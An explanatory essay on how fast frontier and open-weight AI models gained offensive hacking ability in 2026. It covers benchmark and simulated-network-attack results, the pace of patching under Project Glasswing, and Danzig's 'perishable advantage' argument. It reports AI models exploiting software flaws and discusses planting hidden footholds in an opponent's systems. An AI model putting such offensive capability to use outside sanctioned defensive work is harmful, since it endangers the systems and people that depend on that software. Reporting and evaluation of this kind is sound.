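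Chinese models took longer. Kimi K3 came out 100 days after Mythos Preview, but it scored well below GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench and about the same as GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest model in OpenAI's new family. K3 did better on a simulated attack on a company network, which UK AISI thinks would take an expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in six of ten attempts, GPT-5.5 in three and K3 in one. These results come from UK AISI and CAISI, and from UK AISI's earlier tests. With only ten attempts each, the difference between six successes and three could be chance. The network also had no defenders, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company.

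*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found a similar pattern. K3 completed tasks in a set of long attacks where GLM-5.2 had completed none, but it solved none in a harder set.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If the newer range held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would appear between early August and early November 2026. UK AISI warned against using its estimate this way because the estimate came from comparisons with models released before the April jump.

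Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in late October, six and a half months after Mythos Preview. The company had removed hacking material from the training data, and said it did not want to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, and that a similar version trained without the precautions scored 90.5%. Moonshot said the filtered model still did better than its predecessor.

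These scores cannot be compared directly with Mythos Preview's 74% on ExploitBench, because there is no evidence that the two tests are equally hard, and the reported results cover only Moonshot's own models. If the tests were equally hard, K3.1 Pro would be ahead, and the Chinese lag would be under seven months. The results suggest that Chinese hacking ability rose between July and October, but they do not establish that K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos Preview. The filtering also complicates the comparison, because Moonshot evidently could build a stronger hacking model than the one it released.

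### What the months bought

On 22 May, six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, had found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious.

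Repairs were much slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and outside security firms had checked a sample of the results.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own count | 6,202 |
| Likely to prove serious once checked | About 3,900 |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
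| Known to be fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed about 2% of the flaws that were likely to be serious. The figure was bound to be low so early, since developers normally get 90 days to respond and some fix flaws without announcing it. But a serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Companies repairing their own code moved faster with a weaker model. In three weeks, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, which anyone could buy, to fix more than 2,100 flaws. Not all of those flaws were serious, so the totals are not directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that people's time limited repairs more than the model's ability did. The volunteers would have benefited from a longer lead or from more people.

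Sceptics doubt the benefits. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, objected that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check its account. He also rejected the common belief that Mythos Preview finds flaws better than other models. After five months, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, compared Anthropic's claim of 421 fixes in open-source projects with its public list. The main list had 82 entries in one standard catalogue of flaws and 77 in another, a total of at most 159. Unannounced fixes could explain part of the shortfall, but outsiders cannot check how much.

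Patching faster is risky because a patch changes working software and can break an organisation's systems if it isn't tested enough. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. In July 2024 a faulty, badly tested update from CrowdStrike, another security company, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded flights in several countries, though it had nothing to do with flaws found by AI. Anthropic nonetheless advises organisations to spend less time testing patches before installing them, because attackers can use a flaw until the patch is in place.

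There is little public evidence of military or intelligence use. Anthropic said in April that it was discussing Claude Mythos Preview's "offensive and defensive cyber capabilities" with American officials, and in May that it would work with the US and allied governments to add partners. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group at the US government's request and told officials who was in the group. Neither company reported an operation against a foreign target in these announcements, but this is weak evidence that none took place, because an intelligence agency would keep one secret.

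### Danzig's perishable advantage

Richard Danzig, Secretary of the Navy under President Clinton, described this kind of lead before it existed. In *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a ChinaTalk interview recorded in July 2025, he argued that AI gives the first country to use it for hacking an advantage that is "significant but perishable". That country can repair its own systems before others can attack them. It can also gain a hidden foothold in an opponent's software and use the threat to deter attacks. Danzig thinks speed matters because the first mover is better off whether AI ends up favouring attack or defence.

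Danzig argued that the American armed forces are badly placed to move fast. The army, navy and air force each protect their own budgets and promotions, and no service exists for cyberspace, so hacking gets less attention than it should. Danzig also warned against waiting for a future superintelligence to settle the contest. AI improves quickly in some skills and slowly in others, and better hacking models would be a new kind of weapon that would not end the contest.

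The lead proved "perishable" in 2026. OpenAI matched Mythos Preview on ExploitBench in 80 days, about as long as the 90-day window that software developers get to respond to a report. Whether the lead was "significant" is harder to judge. If Epoch is right that older models were already good at finding flaws, defenders could have done much of the work of Project Glasswing earlier, and the first mover's advantage in defence was smaller than Anthropic suggested. Its advantage in exploiting flaws was large, but this was less useful to partners who were repairing their own software.

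Teddy Collins, who helped write the Biden administration's 2024 memorandum on AI and national security, raised a different objection in the interview. Collins agreed that officials should not wait for superintelligence, but had more often seen them make the opposite mistake of expecting AI only to make one existing procedure 30% faster. Danzig accepted this as part of the same problem.

Restricting a model to preserve the advantage also keeps it from other defenders. OpenAI accepted the government's limits on GPT-5.6 Sol for a few weeks but said such a process should not become the norm, because it withholds the best tools from the people protecting systems. Moonshot similarly argues that open weights let organisations inspect old software that few experts look at. On the other side, UK AISI argues that once a dangerous model's weights are public, nobody can withdraw it or monitor its users,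 so the months before then are the defenders' time to prepare. Anthropic has widened access in stages, and since October security professionals who pass its checks have been able to apply for its strongest models.

Danzig's two uses of a lead can also conflict. Chinese organisations run some of the same software as American ones, so a patch to Firefox or the Linux operating system protects both. Each time maintainers fixed a flaw that Project Glasswing had reported, the fix made American systems safer, but it also removed a way into the systems of any rival who installed the patch.
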